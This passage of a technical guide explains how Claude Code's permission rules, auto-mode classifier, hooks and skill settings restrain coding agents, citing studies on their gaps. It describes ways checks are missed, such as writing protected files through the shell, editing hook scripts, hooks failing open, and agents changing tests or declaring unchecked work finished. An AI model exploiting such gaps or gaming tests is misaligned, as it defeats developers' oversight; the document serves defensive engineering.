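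Developers can choose another default, and administrators can switch auto mode off. Claude Code starts in Manual mode instead for organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for US health-privacy law, and for scripted, non-interactive runs. Nobody is present to answer a prompt in a scripted run, so Claude Code denies any call that needs approval unless an allow rule, a hook or the calling program approves it.

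### Listing what is forbidden or what is allowed

Lists of forbidden commands are unreliable because there are usually several ways to get the same result, and the list covers only those its author thought of. An allow list fails more safely. If a developer forgets to list a harmless command, Claude Code prompts for it in Manual mode and refuses it in don't-ask mode, so the mistake causes a delay rather than data loss. Bypass mode removes this advantage because all unlisted commands run anyway.

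An allow list needs constant maintenance. Each new tool or test command interrupts the work until someone approves it or adds a rule, so developers often write very broad rules. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands, with 5% allowing any shell command and another 43% allowing an interpreter such as Python to run anything. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether the last two figures are shares of all users or only of those with such a rule. A rule that allows Python with any arguments approves every Python program, including one the agent has just written, so it offers little more protection than having no list.

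In auto mode, Claude Code ignores these very broad allow rules, because otherwise the commands most able to cause damage would bypass the classifier. Narrow allow rules still apply, and the calls they match normally skip the classifier. Adding an allow rule therefore means deciding that the commands it matches need no further review.

### How many written rules have a matching control?

*When "Do Not" Is Not deny* (Yan, 2026) measured how often the security rules in CLAUDE.md files have an equivalent among Claude Code's built-in controls. Yan collected files from 481 public repositories through GitHub's code search in August 2026. A program split them into lines or sentences and kept the 4,661 segments that contained words such as "must", "never" or "ask before". A language model then classed 870 of these, from 201 repositories, as security rules, meaning that breaking them could cause security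 or privacy harm. It also judged whether a built-in control could apply each rule.

A control matched a rule only if it covered the same action, target and condition and, where the rule required approval, required it from the same person. A control did not count if it worked only by also blocking many safe actions. Yan included permission rules, permission modes, sandbox settings and managed settings, but excluded hooks because they need custom code or rely on a model's judgement.

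Yan then drew 180 segments, 60 from each of three groups the model had sorted them into: not security-related, security rules without a match, and security rules with a match. Two security practitioners each labelled all 180 without seeing the model's answers or each other's. Yan weighted the results by the real size of each group.

| Standard | Security rules with a matching control | 95% confidence interval |
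|---|---|---|
| Language model, all 870 rules | 16.6% | 12.5–21.4% |
| One practitioner, loose standard | 14.3% | 7.6–23.4% |
| Both practitioners, strict standard after settling disagreements | 4.4% | 2.6–6.7% |

Under the loose standard, a rule counted as enforceable if a control could target the command, path or domain in it. The strict standard also required the control to limit the agent in the way the rule described. Yan treats 4.4% as the main result and gives a range of about 4 to 16%, because the choice of standard changes the figure more than sampling error does.

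The practitioners applied the definition consistently. Of the 115 segments that both considered security rules, they agreed on 111 about whether a matching control existed (Cohen's κ = 0.89, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They agreed less on which segments were security rules at all (κ = 0.77). The model found every match that the practitioners accepted, but they accepted only 35% of the matches it reported. It had been instructed to count uncertain cases as matches, which probably explains some of the rejected matches.

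The word search also missed many rules. One practitioner read 50 complete files and found 95 security rules, of which the search had caught 63 (66.3%). The rules it missed included some written as plain statements of fact. These missed rules may have matching controls more or less often than those it caught, so the 4.4% applies only to the kind of rule the search could find.

The sample consists mostly of small, recent projects, and 58% of the repositories had no stars, GitHub's measure of popularity. When Yan ran the same model on an older collection of files, the estimate was 25.1% instead of 16.6%, but no one checked those labels by hand. The share depends on the sample and the standard used, but in every measurement most rules had no match.

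These figures measure how many rules have a matching built-in control, not how many rules teams enforce. A rule without a match may be enforced elsewhere, for example by a hook, by automatic checks on the server that receives the code, or by an organisation's own tools. Yan also counted a match if a suitable control existed, whether or not the repository had switched it on. A developer can't tell from the file whether a rule is enforced. A rule's wording is little help in predicting whether it has a match. In the model's labels, the match rate was 19% for rules with "do not", 23% for "never" and 7% for "must", with wide and overlapping uncertainty.

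### Why so few rules match

Some written rules translate directly into permission rules. Yan gives the example "Do not run rails credentials", which forbids a command that handles a web application's stored passwords. A deny rule for that command expresses the whole instruction.

The written rule "run npm publish only when cutting a release" depends on a condition that isn't in the command, which publishes a software package and has the same text whether or not a release is due. A deny rule would block the release, and an ask rule would prompt every time, so Yan counts the written rule as having no matching permission rule.

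That may be too strict in practice. Yan accepts an ask rule as a match for "commit and push only when asked", even though it also prompts every time. In both cases, the prompt lets the developer decide whether the condition holds. A team that publishes once a month would hardly notice the extra prompts. Teams can probably guard against more than 4.4% of what their files forbid if they accept controls somewhat broader than the rules they wrote.

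A permission rule can't fully enforce "Never commit secrets" because it can recognise the command that commits files but can't check whether those files contain a password. A deny rule for known password files may keep some secrets away from the agent, but it won't stop the agent from committing a password that somebody pasted into ordinary code. Enforcing the full rule takes a program that scans the content.

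Another example in the study is "delete the team only after all members have shut down", where the members are probably helper agents. Claude Code's permission check receives the request to delete the team, but not the status of each member. An ask rule would pass the decision to a developer, who may not know whether every member has stopped. A separate check could look this up if the members report their status somewhere.

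Custom code may be able to check many of the unmatched rules. In an exploratory classification, the model classified 446 of the 870 rules as checkable this way and only 181 as needing open-ended judgement. No person verified these labels, so they are more useful for deciding what to investigate than as measurements.

### Do people read the prompts?

An ask rule makes Claude Code pause, but whether it prevents harm depends on the person who answers. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and Anthropic later reported 97%. These rates do not by themselves show carelessness, because a careful developer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless.

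Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. It never ran, whatever the tester chose. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command, whereas auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. The testers refused just six of the 116 commands that auto mode let through, so their review would have added little to auto mode's.

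Testers refused about 17% of prompts early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This drop is consistent with approval fatigue, where people stop reading requests because they see so many. It could also partly reflect which testers reached 50 prompts, since those who approve everything get through more of them.

The 13.6% probably shouldn't be applied to developers in general. The testers worked in an artificial environment where they had nothing of their own to lose, and a developer with access to a live database may read more carefully. Anthropic also published the result in the announcement that made auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. But the gap is very large, and the study gives good reason to doubt that a long series of approvals amounts to careful review.

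Anthropic found a gap in the same direction in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for and that was at least as severe as damage to live systems, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the sessions. Because they were not randomly assigned to the two modes, differences between users or tasks may explain part of the gap.

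These results suggest reserving ask rules for rare, consequential commands, such as publishing a package. Ask rules still prompt in auto mode, where most routine prompts disappear, so developers may pay more attention to the few that remain. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they don't approve everything, although they may reject plans because they prefer a different design. A deny rule is better for a command that should never run, because it doesn't depend on anyone's attention.

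### How often auto mode gets it wrong

Auto mode replaces most of these human decisions with a two-stage classifier. The first stage is a quick yes-or-no check that leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the same classifier reasons through the case before deciding. According to Anthropic, the first stage alone flagged 8.5% of harmless actions in a test on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. Adding the second stage cut this to 0.4% but also let more dangerous actions through.

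Anthropic has published several estimates of how many dangerous actions auto mode misses:

| Test | Dangerous actions that auto mode allowed |
|---|---|
| 52 real cases where Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted | 17% |
| 1,000 invented attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
| 1,053 dangerous commands from the experiment with testers | 11% |
| Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, before and after Anthropic improved the classifier | 12%, then 7% |

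The tests used different actions and different versions of the classifier, so the rates do not show a trend. The 17% miss rate is the most relevant to ordinary mistakes because it comes from real work, but with only 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be about 9% to 30%. Over ten independent dangerous actions, even a 7% miss rate gives about a 52% chance that at least one gets through, and a 17% rate gives about an 84% chance.

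In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user might ask Claude to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) without intending it to overwrite the shared history. Anthropic considers auto mode a large improvement over skipping permissions, but not a replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

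Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test auto mode against prompt injection, and reports that none of the 72 attack scenarios, tried ten times each, succeeded against three Claude models. This is limited evidence that the classifier works, because the models resisted almost all of the attacks without it. The average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09% when auto mode was off. Review made a bigger difference for OpenAI's Codex, where a similar automatic mode reduced the attacks' success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%.

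The classifier can apply some written rules that a pattern cannot express. According to Anthropic, the classifier reads the user's messages and CLAUDE.md as well as the proposed actions. If a developer says "wait until I review before deploying", the classifier should block deployments until the developer lifts the restriction in a later message. Yan's list of controls did not include auto mode, and Yan excluded hooks that rely on a model's judgement, so the study does not show how many of the unmatched rules a classifier could help with. The classifier is also less dependable than a deny rule, because it may misjudge the situation and the restriction may be lost when Claude Code condenses the conversation.

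The classifier's defaults may also conflict with a project's own rules. Anthropic's engineering account listed direct pushes to the main branch among the actions that auto mode blocks, but the current documentation lists pushes to the repository's default branch as allowed. A team with "never push to main" in its instruction file should therefore add a deny or ask rule for pushes. The team can also protect the branch on the server that hosts the code, so that the server rejects the push however the agent writes the command.

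## How do hooks check an action before and after it runs?

A permission rule compares a tool call with a pattern, whereas a hook runs developer-written code. That code can inspect the text an agent is about to write to a file, check which branch the project is on, or query another program to find out whether a release is due. Yan's tentative classification suggests that such code could check about half of the security rules developers write in CLAUDE.md. But if a hook fails, Claude Code normally lets the action go ahead.

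### A file-protection hook, step by step

Anthropic's guide to hooks includes a short script that stops Claude from editing sensitive files: `.env`, which often holds passwords; `package-lock.json`, which records the exact versions of a JavaScript project's dependencies; and everything in `.git/`, where Git keeps the project's history. The developer saves the script in the project and registers it in a settings file under the `PreToolUse` event, which occurs before each tool call. The developer also sets the matcher to `Edit|Write`, so the script runs only for the Edit and Write tools.

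Suppose the model asks to edit the `.env` file of a web shop. Claude Code finds that the Edit tool fits the matcher, starts the script and sends it the call as JSON, a text format made up of named fields. Reduced to the fields that matter here, the input looks like this:

```json
{
  "hook_event_name": "PreToolUse",
  "tool_name": "Edit",
  "tool_input": { "file_path": "/home/ana/shop/.env" }
}
```

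The script, slightly shortened, is:

```bash
#!/bin/bash
INPUT=$(cat)
FILE=$(echo "$INPUT" | jq -r '.tool_input.file_path // empty')
PROTECTED=(".env" "package-lock.json" ".git/")

for name in "${PROTECTED[@]}"; do
  if [[ "$FILE" == *"$name"* ]]; then
    echo "Blocked: $FILE is protected" >&2
    exit 2
  fi
done
exit 0
```

`cat` reads everything Claude Code sends, and `jq`, a separate program for reading JSON, extracts the path. If the call has no path, `FILE` stays empty. The loop compares the path with each protected name. The asterisks match any text, so the name can appear anywhere in the path. This check is simple but imprecise, so the script also blocks edits to `.env.example`, a template that many projects share on purpose, and to a source file called `app.environment.ts`.

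If a name matches, the script writes a message to its error output (`>&2`) and ends with exit code 2 (an exit code is the number a program returns when it finishes). Claude Code then blocks the edit and passes the message to the model, which can try something else. If no name matches, the script prints nothing and ends with exit code 0, and the edit goes on to the ordinary permission check.

### Decisions beyond yes and no

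With exit codes alone, a hook can only block a call or return no decision. To give a more specific decision, the script exits with 0 and prints JSON. "Deny" blocks the call, and "ask" prompts the developer, which suits cases the script can't settle. "Allow" skips the usual prompt, but deny and ask permission rules still apply. Non-interactive runs also support "defer", which stops the session and keeps the call so that the surrounding program can get an answer and resume.

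Pre-call hooks run before Claude Code checks the permission mode, so a denial holds even when the developer has bypassed permissions. If several hooks match the same call, Claude Code runs them in parallel and applies the strictest result. From strictest to least strict, the results are deny, defer, ask and allow. One hook's denial doesn't stop the others from finishing, so if one hook denies a deployment and another posts in the team's chat that a deployment has started, the team still gets the message.

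A hook can also rewrite a call's inputs before the tool runs, for example to remove a password. According to Anthropic, if two hooks rewrite the same call, the tool uses the inputs from whichever hook finishes last, which can vary from call to call. If a safety check rewrites a call, no other hook should therefore rewrite that call.

### What happens when a hook fails

The table shows the possible outcomes for a script that runs before a tool call, according to Anthropic's current reference. "Goes ahead" means the hook does not stop the call, though a permission rule still might.

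| What the script does | Default result | Result with `onFailure` set to `"block"` |
|---|---|---|
| Returns 0 and prints nothing | Call goes ahead | Call goes ahead |
| Returns 0 and prints a valid decision | Claude Code applies the decision | Claude Code applies the decision |
| Returns 2 | Claude Code blocks the call | Claude Code blocks the call |
| Returns 1 or another code, with no decision | Call goes ahead | Claude Code blocks the call |
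| Cannot start, for example because the file is missing | Call goes ahead | Claude Code blocks the call |
| Reaches its time limit | Call goes ahead | Claude Code blocks the call |
| Returns 0 but prints faulty JSON | Call goes ahead | Claude Code blocks the call |

If a hook script ends with exit code 1, Claude Code shows an error notice and continues with the tool call. Developers may reasonably expect it to block the call, since Unix programs conventionally return 1 to report a failure and a Python script that crashes usually does the same. Exit code 2 always blocks a tool call, even if the script also prints "allow".

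A hook script has a default time limit of ten minutes, so a check that waits for an unreachable server can hold up the agent for that long and then let the call through.

These defaults make sense for a hook that formats code, because a broken formatter shouldn't stop all work. They are dangerous for a safety check, because a broken check looks much like one that has found nothing wrong, and nobody reads the error notice in an unattended session. The developer may also have given the agent more freedom because they were relying on the check.

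*Rebuild Dossier* (Fawcett, 2026) presents an open-source tool that makes agents rebuild applications under rules the paper describes as mechanically enforced. According to a later correction, the hook for one of the rules had crashed on every call, and the harness had treated each crash as a non-blocking error. No released version enforced the rule until 22 September 2026. The blocks in Fawcett's evaluation had come from a separate hook in the test setup, so the results did not reveal that the released hook was broken.

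### Refusing when in doubt

Since version 2.1.295, developers can set `onFailure` to `"block"` for hooks that run a script or call a web address. To test this, Anthropic suggests registering a hook with a script that doesn't exist, then asking Claude to run a harmless command such as `ls`, which Claude Code should refuse to run.

This setting catches only failures that Claude Code detects, and the file-protection script can fail undetected. If `jq` is missing from the machine, the shell prints an error, leaves `FILE` empty and moves on to the next line. An empty path matches none of the protected names, so the script returns 0 and the edit goes ahead. The error message appears only in the debug log, so the failure otherwise looks the same as a successful check.

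A safer script refuses unless each step has worked. The lines that read the input could become:

```bash
refuse() { echo "Blocked: $1" >&2; exit 2; }

INPUT=$(cat) || refuse "could not read the request"
FILE=$(jq -er '.tool_input.file_path' <<< "$INPUT") || refuse "found no file path"
[ -n "$FILE" ] || refuse "the file path is empty"
```

The two bars mean "if this step fails, do the following", and the `-e` option makes `jq` report a failure when the field is missing. The script now returns 0 only after it has found a path and compared it with the whole list. It still needs `onFailure`, because a script that never starts can't block an edit. Blocking every edit the script can't check will sometimes stop harmless ones, but the developer will notice those, whereas a harmful edit that is allowed may go unnoticed for weeks.

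Hooks also fail differently in different harnesses. In Anthropic's Agent SDK, a library for building other agents, a hook written as a function inside the program blocks the tool call if it takes too long. Claude Code itself differs on Windows machines without Git Bash, where a failed pre-call script can block the call by default. Codex's hooks use the same terms as Claude Code's, but a crash may not have the same effect. A team that copies a safety hook to another product should repeat the missing-script test there.

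### After the call

After a successful edit, a `PostToolUse` hook can run the tests that cover the file or scan it for passwords. If the hook exits with code 2, Claude Code passes its error message to the model, which can then fix the problem. The hook cannot undo the call, so it does not protect against deleting a database or publishing a package.

A post-call hook can still prevent some later harm by changing a tool's result before the model sees it. For example, it can remove a customer's address from the results of a database query, so the address never enters the context window even though the query has run.

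Post-call hooks are useful for keeping a log, but Claude Code's `PostToolUse` event covers only successful calls. Failed calls trigger a separate event, `PostToolUseFailure`. A shell command can delete half a folder and then fail, and a log of successful calls would omit it. A developer who wants a full record can log each call before it runs or log both events.

### At the end of the turn

A `Stop` hook runs when Claude finishes responding. If it exits with code 2, Claude has to keep working. The hook can run the project's tests and send Claude the error messages until the tests pass. This corrects a common failure in which an agent reports that the work is finished without checking it.

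A `Stop` hook can't always prevent a turn from ending. If it blocks eight times in a row without progress, Claude Code overrides it and ends the turn with a warning, though developers can raise this limit. The hook doesn't run if the user interrupts the session, and if the connection to the model fails, Claude Code triggers a different event that can't block anything. The `onFailure` setting has no effect on `Stop` hooks, because the agent can't repair a hook that won't run. A broken end-of-turn check therefore always lets the turn end. A team that must never accept code with failing tests should run the tests again on the server that receives the code.

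The check is also only as good as the tests. An agent that has to make the tests pass might change them instead of the program. A pre-call hook that protects the test files reduces that risk, but it also blocks legitimate changes to those files.

### Hooks that only add text

Some hooks add text to the model's context at a chosen moment. For example, a hook can repeat the project's main conventions each time Claude Code condenses the conversation. Claude Code always runs these hooks, but the model isn't forced to follow the text. Anthropic recommends writing the text as plain facts ("this project uses Bun") rather than commands, because Claude may mistake a command that appears mid-session for prompt injection.

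An instruction may be more effective if a hook repeats it when it applies. *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (2026) describes a hook in a research harness that looks for signs that the agent is about to submit its work, and reminds it to run the failing test if it hasn't yet. The prompt already contained this rule, but only at the start. Adding the hook raised the score from 62.5 to 72.5 on the tasks used to develop the harness. This result covers one change with one model and one programming language, and scores on development tasks tend to overstate the benefit of changes chosen using those tasks. Well-timed reminders are still a plausible remedy for the decline that McMillan saw over a session.

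### Hooks that ask a model

A script can check a file name, but it can't judge whether a change "weakens the login checks". For such questions, Claude Code has prompt hooks, which send the call and a question to a Claude model (by default Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models) for a yes-or-no answer. Agent hooks start a helper agent that can read files and search the code for up to 50 steps before it decides. Anthropic calls agent hooks experimental and recommends scripts for production work.

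The model's answer may be wrong or differ between identical calls. These hooks also lack the `onFailure` setting. They suit questions where a mistake is tolerable or where there would otherwise be no check.

The wording of a rule greatly affects how accurately a model applies it. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) tested models on 2,643 invented tool calls that reviewers had labelled against 28 rules. Adding examples and counterexamples to each rule raised the share of violations detected on all 23 models compared, by 5.5 to 26.1 percentage points, and reduced false alarms on 21 of them. One model, Jev 1.14, went from catching 89.3% of violations to catching 98.2%, while its false alarms fell from 30.6% to 4.8% of 252 harmless actions. It typically took 120 milliseconds per decision.

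Even at 98.2%, about one violation in 56 gets through. The result comes from synthetic data, and Beno works for Agent Approve, a vendor in this field. Still, the advice is easy to follow. A prompt hook with three examples of risky deployments and three of safe ones will probably do better than one with just the question "Is this a risky deployment?"

### Are hooks reference monitors?

Computer security has had a standard for such checks since 1972, when James Anderson described the reference monitor in a study for the US Air Force. A reference monitor decides whether a program may access protected data. Anderson set three conditions for it, which *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) restates for agents: the system must invoke the check on every access, nobody must be able to tamper with it, and it must be small enough to verify.

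Hooks only partly meet the first condition. Claude Code runs a matching pre-call hook in every permission mode and for subagent calls, but only for the tools the matcher names. The file-protection hook matches Edit and Write, so it doesn't run if the model changes `.env` through a shell command. Fawcett's test hooks had the same gap and missed writes made through the shell or Python. They also compared paths as text, so they didn't match a protected file under another name.

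Adding the Bash tool to the matcher would not fix the original script. A shell call has a `command` field but no `file_path`, so the script would find an empty path and let every command through. The stricter version would refuse every command. To block only the commands that change protected files, the script would have to work out which files each command changes.

Matchers can fail without an error message. They are case-sensitive, and a matcher that gives only the name of an external tool server matches none of its tools. Existing hooks can also miss actions taken through new tools. For example, hooks for Bash did not cover shell commands that Claude started through the Monitor tool until version 2.1.314. For a rule that a simple pattern can express, Anthropic recommends the permission system over a hook that relies on Claude Code's command filter, because the filter is only best-effort.

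For hooks that must detect every file change, Anthropic suggests scanning the project at the end of each turn, or after each shell command with `git status`. Both scans find a change only after it has happened. By default, `git status` also omits ignored files, and most projects ignore `.env`, so this scan could miss changes to `.env`, the first file on the script's list. A `FileChanged` hook watches files by name and runs even when a shell command rewrites one, but it cannot prevent the change.

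A more basic limit, which no matcher removes, is that a pre-call hook checks only the call the model requests, not what the resulting program does. For example, `npm test` runs whatever the project's test scripts contain, including any code the agent has just written. *Kairos* (2026) notes that all monitors placed where the harness dispatches tool calls share this limit, because they observe only the actions an agent declares. It instead places its monitor where data enters and leaves an isolated environment. *Tether* (2026) traces the requests a running command makes to the operating system and uses them to infer actions such as reading, copying or uploading. The trace does not show exactly where each piece of data went, so *Tether* assumes more data flow than may have occurred. As a result, it will sometimes treat a harmless command as suspicious, which is safer than missing a harmful one.

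How well a hook is protected from tampering depends on where it is stored. The example script and the settings that register it are both inside the project, and the script's list of protected files includes neither. Claude Code normally picks up changes to hook settings during a session, so a bad edit can take effect immediately. Hooks in managed settings are safer because user and project settings can't switch them off. But if a managed hook calls a script that the agent can edit, the agent can still change what the hook does. A downloaded repository can also contain its own hooks.

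Short scripts do best on the third condition. One person can read the file-protection script in a few minutes and test it on a handful of paths. But a short script can still miss cases, and its result also depends on the shell, `jq` and Claude Code, which are much larger. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* acknowledges a similar problem with its own control, which is a fixed function of one piece of text and involves no model, but relies on matching text that an adversary could write differently. Nobody can verify a model-based hook in Anderson's sense, because reading its prompt does not show how the model will answer.

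A hook is therefore a partial reference monitor. It works well for actions that go through one known tool and whose target appears in the request, but poorly for shell commands.

### Turning written rules into checks

Writing a script for every rule takes time. *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) describes a system that uses language models to turn an instruction file into checks. It first splits the file but keeps the headings, so that "use pytest" under "Backend" doesn't also apply to the website. A model then rewrites each instruction as a complete rule and sorts it by whether a check would need to examine commands, source code, or the project's structure. Claude Code then writes a Python check for each rule. For structural rules that require judgement, a model reviews the change and can only issue a warning.

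*ContextCov* checks commands with shims instead of the harness's hooks. A shim is a small replacement for a monitored program, placed ahead of the real one in the shell's search path. When the agent runs `npm`, the shim checks the command, then either starts the real `npm` or blocks the command. A script that calls `npm` by name normally reaches the shim too, so a shim can catch some nested commands that a pre-call hook would miss. Sharma designed it for well-meaning agents that make mistakes and does not present it as a security barrier.

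The system interprets vague rules strictly. For example, it takes "use pnpm" to forbid three other package managers everywhere in the project, even if the developer meant only one folder. Developers can read and edit the checks before using them, and they need to because the checks sometimes flag code that breaks no rule. Human reviewers examined 384 of the violations that the checks had flagged in existing code and agreed with 82.8% of them.

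Sharma then ran 300 programming tasks from 12 Python projects with OpenCode and GPT-5.2. Agents in all three groups had an instruction file. Two groups also got up to five rounds of feedback, one from a model acting as critic and the other from *ContextCov*'s checks.

| Group | Final code with no violations | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction file only | 67.0% | 53.0% |
| With a model as critic | 50.3% | 52.3% |
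| With *ContextCov* | 88.3% | 57.3% |

The compliance figures favour *ContextCov* because its own checks counted the violations. Its agents could correct their code using feedback from those same checks, which the other agents never saw. If a check implemented a rule incorrectly, code that passed it still counted as compliant. The model critic found no problems in the final code for 30.1% of *ContextCov*'s results and 29.2% of those from agents with only the instruction file, which is practically no difference. The critic may be unreliable, but its review gives no independent support for the improvement.

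The 50.3% is doubtful for another reason. Sharma reports that the critic group had 151 clean results out of 300 and an average of 1.01 violations on both the executable checks and the critic's own review, which are supposed to be different measures. Such a coincidence is unlikely, so one set of figures may have been copied from the other. The result therefore doesn't establish that model feedback makes agents break more rules.

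The figures for solved tasks are more trustworthy because they come from the benchmark's own tests. In *ContextCov*, agents with the checks solved 22 tasks that agents with only the instruction file did not, and failed nine that those agents solved (p = 0.031). The checks did not reduce the number of tasks solved, although the average task took 422 seconds instead of 328. A model wrote the instruction files from each project's documentation, so they may be clearer and easier to check than the files developers write.

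### Access policies from prose

*Prose2Policy (P2P)* (Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, 2026) addresses the narrower problem of rules about who may do what. The system takes a sentence such as "Nurses may read prescriptions but not change them" and splits it into separate rules. For each rule, it extracts the decision, the person, the action, the resource, and any condition or purpose. It then writes the rule in Rego, the language of a widely used program for deciding on access requests. The policy denies everything it does not explicitly allow. The system also checks that the policy compiles and tests it on requests it should accept and others it should refuse.

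Of 485 access rules from an existing collection, the system accepted 389 as clear enough, and 371 of those (95.3%) compiled into policies. Of the compiled policies, 82.2% accepted a request they should accept, and 98.9% refused one they should refuse. The refusal figure is weaker evidence that the policies are correct, because a policy that refuses everything would pass every refusal test. Overall, 305 of the original 485 rules (63%) produced policies that compiled and accepted the request they should accept.

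Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy attribute most of the failures to faulty tests rather than faulty policies. A faulty policy can also pass its tests, because the system derives the tests from its own reading of the sentence. If it misreads the sentence, the policy and the test can agree and both be wrong. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy plan to separate the two. They did not test coding agents, whose rules often depend on the state of a project rather than on a person's role. A hook could pass a tool call to this kind of policy, but it would still have to translate a shell command into an action and a resource, which is the harder part.

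Checks generated by more recent models are still not reliable enough to use without review. *SpecGuardBench* (2026) tested four coding agents, including Claude Code with Opus 5 and Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, on writing checks from specifications for 291 tasks. None produced faithful checks for more than 63% of the tasks. The false alarms came from checks that were stricter than the specification. A developer can save time by asking an agent to draft a hook, but should read the hook and test it on several permitted and forbidden actions before relying on it.

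### Do hooks reduce violations?

No published experiment seems to isolate the effect of hooks on rule-breaking. Such an experiment would give the same agent the same tasks and the same written rule, add a hook for half of the runs, and count violations with a method independent of the hook. For a narrow prohibition, we already know that the call does not happen if the hook runs and returns 2. The open questions are how often agents reach the same result through a tool the hook doesn't cover, and how much legitimate work the hook blocks.

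*ContextCov* comes closest to showing what a hook adds to a written rule, but it used shims and feedback on finished code, and it scored its own results. *AgentGuard* (2026) compares 300 ordinary runs of Claude Code with 300 runs that have added guardrails, and counts unnecessary refusals as well as failures. But it tests a package of guardrails learned from earlier abnormal runs, so it can't isolate the effect of a hook. The gate in Dhuri's boundary tests stopped every forbidden request, but it ran outside the harness, between the agent and a service.

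*TellOnce* (2026) suggests that the benefit of checks may be modest when rules concern preferences rather than forbidden commands. Its system learns rules from developers' corrections, checks whether the agent follows them and revises the final output if the agent has broken any. On one benchmark, agents violated 18.2% of preferences when they received all the rules as text, and 14.5% with the full system. The results varied by a few points between runs, so the true gain could be smaller. The remaining violations show that a check cannot enforce a rule if it cannot reliably detect when the agent has broken it.

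## What does a skill restrict, and what does it only advise?

A hook enforces a rule written as code, but during a release or a database migration, a team often wants the agent to follow a procedure with many steps. Developers can write that procedure as a skill. The skill file can also contain settings, some of which Claude Code enforces. One of these settings, `allowed-tools`, removes approval prompts, although its name suggests a restriction.

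### How a skill loads

Every skill's folder contains a file named `SKILL.md`, which starts with settings, called the frontmatter, followed by instructions in ordinary text. The folder can also contain scripts, reference documents and templates. Agent Skills' *Specification*, an open standard that Claude Code follows, defines six settings. The name and description are required, while the licence, compatibility notes, other metadata and `allowed-tools` are optional. Claude Code adds others, including settings that control who may start the skill.

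The model sees each skill's name and description from the start, and these take about 100 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The full instructions load only when the developer or the model invokes the skill, and Agent Skills recommends keeping them under 5,000 tokens. Reference files load when the agent opens them. A script in the skill's folder normally runs only when the agent calls it, and that call goes through the same permission check as any other command.

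A skill's author can inject a command's output into the skill's text by marking the command with an exclamation mark. Claude Code runs the command while it prepares the text and replaces the command with its output. Anthropic describes a skill for summarising uncommitted changes that inserts the current changes this way. The command runs before the model has seen the skill. Claude Code checks the permission rules but doesn't ask the developer to approve the command. Outside auto mode, it cancels the whole skill unless the check approves the command. In auto mode, if a command would need approval, Claude Code usually tells the model to run it instead, and the model's call then goes through the usual review.

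A skill that warns about a danger helps only if it loads in time, and the model uses the skill's description to decide when to load it. By default, Claude Code limits the list of skills to 1% of the context window. If the list exceeds that limit, Claude Code keeps all the names but drops descriptions, starting with those of the skills the developer uses least. A skill for restoring a live database, which a team may need twice a year, would be among the first to lose its description.

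After a skill loads, its instructions stay in the conversation. When Claude Code condenses the conversation, it keeps only the first 5,000 tokens of each skill and 25,000 tokens across all skills, starting with the most recently used, so five long skills can leave no room for a sixth. Prohibitions are best placed near the top of the file, where they are most likely to be kept.

### What `allowed-tools` does

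The `allowed-tools` field approves the listed tools in advance. If a skill sets `allowed-tools: Read Grep`, Claude can read and search files without asking for permission. Every other tool stays available, and the developer's permission rules and the permission mode govern its use. Agent Skills describes the listed tools as "pre-approved" and warns that support for the field may vary between products.

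The name is easy to misunderstand. CodeSignal's *Configuring Skills with Frontmatter*, part of a training course, recommends listing only Read, Grep and Glob for skills that analyse code without changing it, as if the list blocked other tools. The list is harmless, but it won't stop a code-review skill from editing the code. In accept-edits mode, an edit in the working directory would go through without a prompt.

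In don't-ask mode, Claude Code denies every call that would otherwise need a prompt. The permission mode blocks those calls, though the field can seem to be what restricts the agent to the listed tools. A colleague who runs the same skill in another mode won't have that protection.

According to Anthropic, a skill's approvals last until the user's next message. If Claude asks a question and the developer answers, the skill's instructions remain in the conversation but its approvals end. Invoking the skill again restores them. An unattended run may consist of a single prompt followed by hours of work, so the approvals can last from when the skill loads until the run ends. Deny and ask rules still override these approvals.

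Claude Code's treatment of skills in unfamiliar repositories also seems to have changed. In June 2026, Anthropic's documentation stated that a project skill's `allowed-tools` took effect only after the developer accepted a dialog to trust the folder. By October, Anthropic was warning that the field applies even in scripted runs in folders the developer has never trusted. Developers who learned the earlier behaviour may be relying on a trust check that no longer exists.

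### Other fields that look like limits

Several other Claude Code fields restrict something, but often not what a developer might expect.

| Field | Effect | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| `allowed-tools` | Approves the listed tools in advance | Until the user's next message |
| `disallowed-tools` | Takes the listed tools away from the model | Until the user's next message |
| `disable-model-invocation: true` | Stops Claude from starting the skill on its own | While the field is set |
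| `user-invocable: false` | Stops the user from starting the skill, but not Claude | While the field is set |
| `paths` | Makes Claude load the skill automatically only when it works with matching files | While the field is set |
| `hooks` | Runs the skill's own hooks | From when the skill is invoked until the session ends |

The `disallowed-tools` field restricts which tools the agent can use, as many people probably think `allowed-tools` does. But the restriction lasts only until the developer's next message. If a review skill removes the Edit and Write tools and the developer replies "thanks, carry on", both tools become available again, even though the review is still under way. Blocking them for longer requires a deny rule.

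Anthropic recommends `disable-model-invocation` for skills such as `/deploy`, so that Claude doesn't deploy merely because the code looks ready. If Claude tries to start such a skill anyway, Claude Code blocks the call and instructs the model not to carry out the steps another way. That instruction is only advice, so a model with shell access could still propose the deployment command itself. Only a permission rule or hook for that command would restrict it.

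A developer can also accidentally give Claude permission to run a skill. Claude Code treats a skill's name as permission when it appears with its slash after other text in a message. For example, "please check the wording of /deploy" permits a deployment that the developer didn't ask for. Anthropic advises leaving off the slash when writing about a skill.

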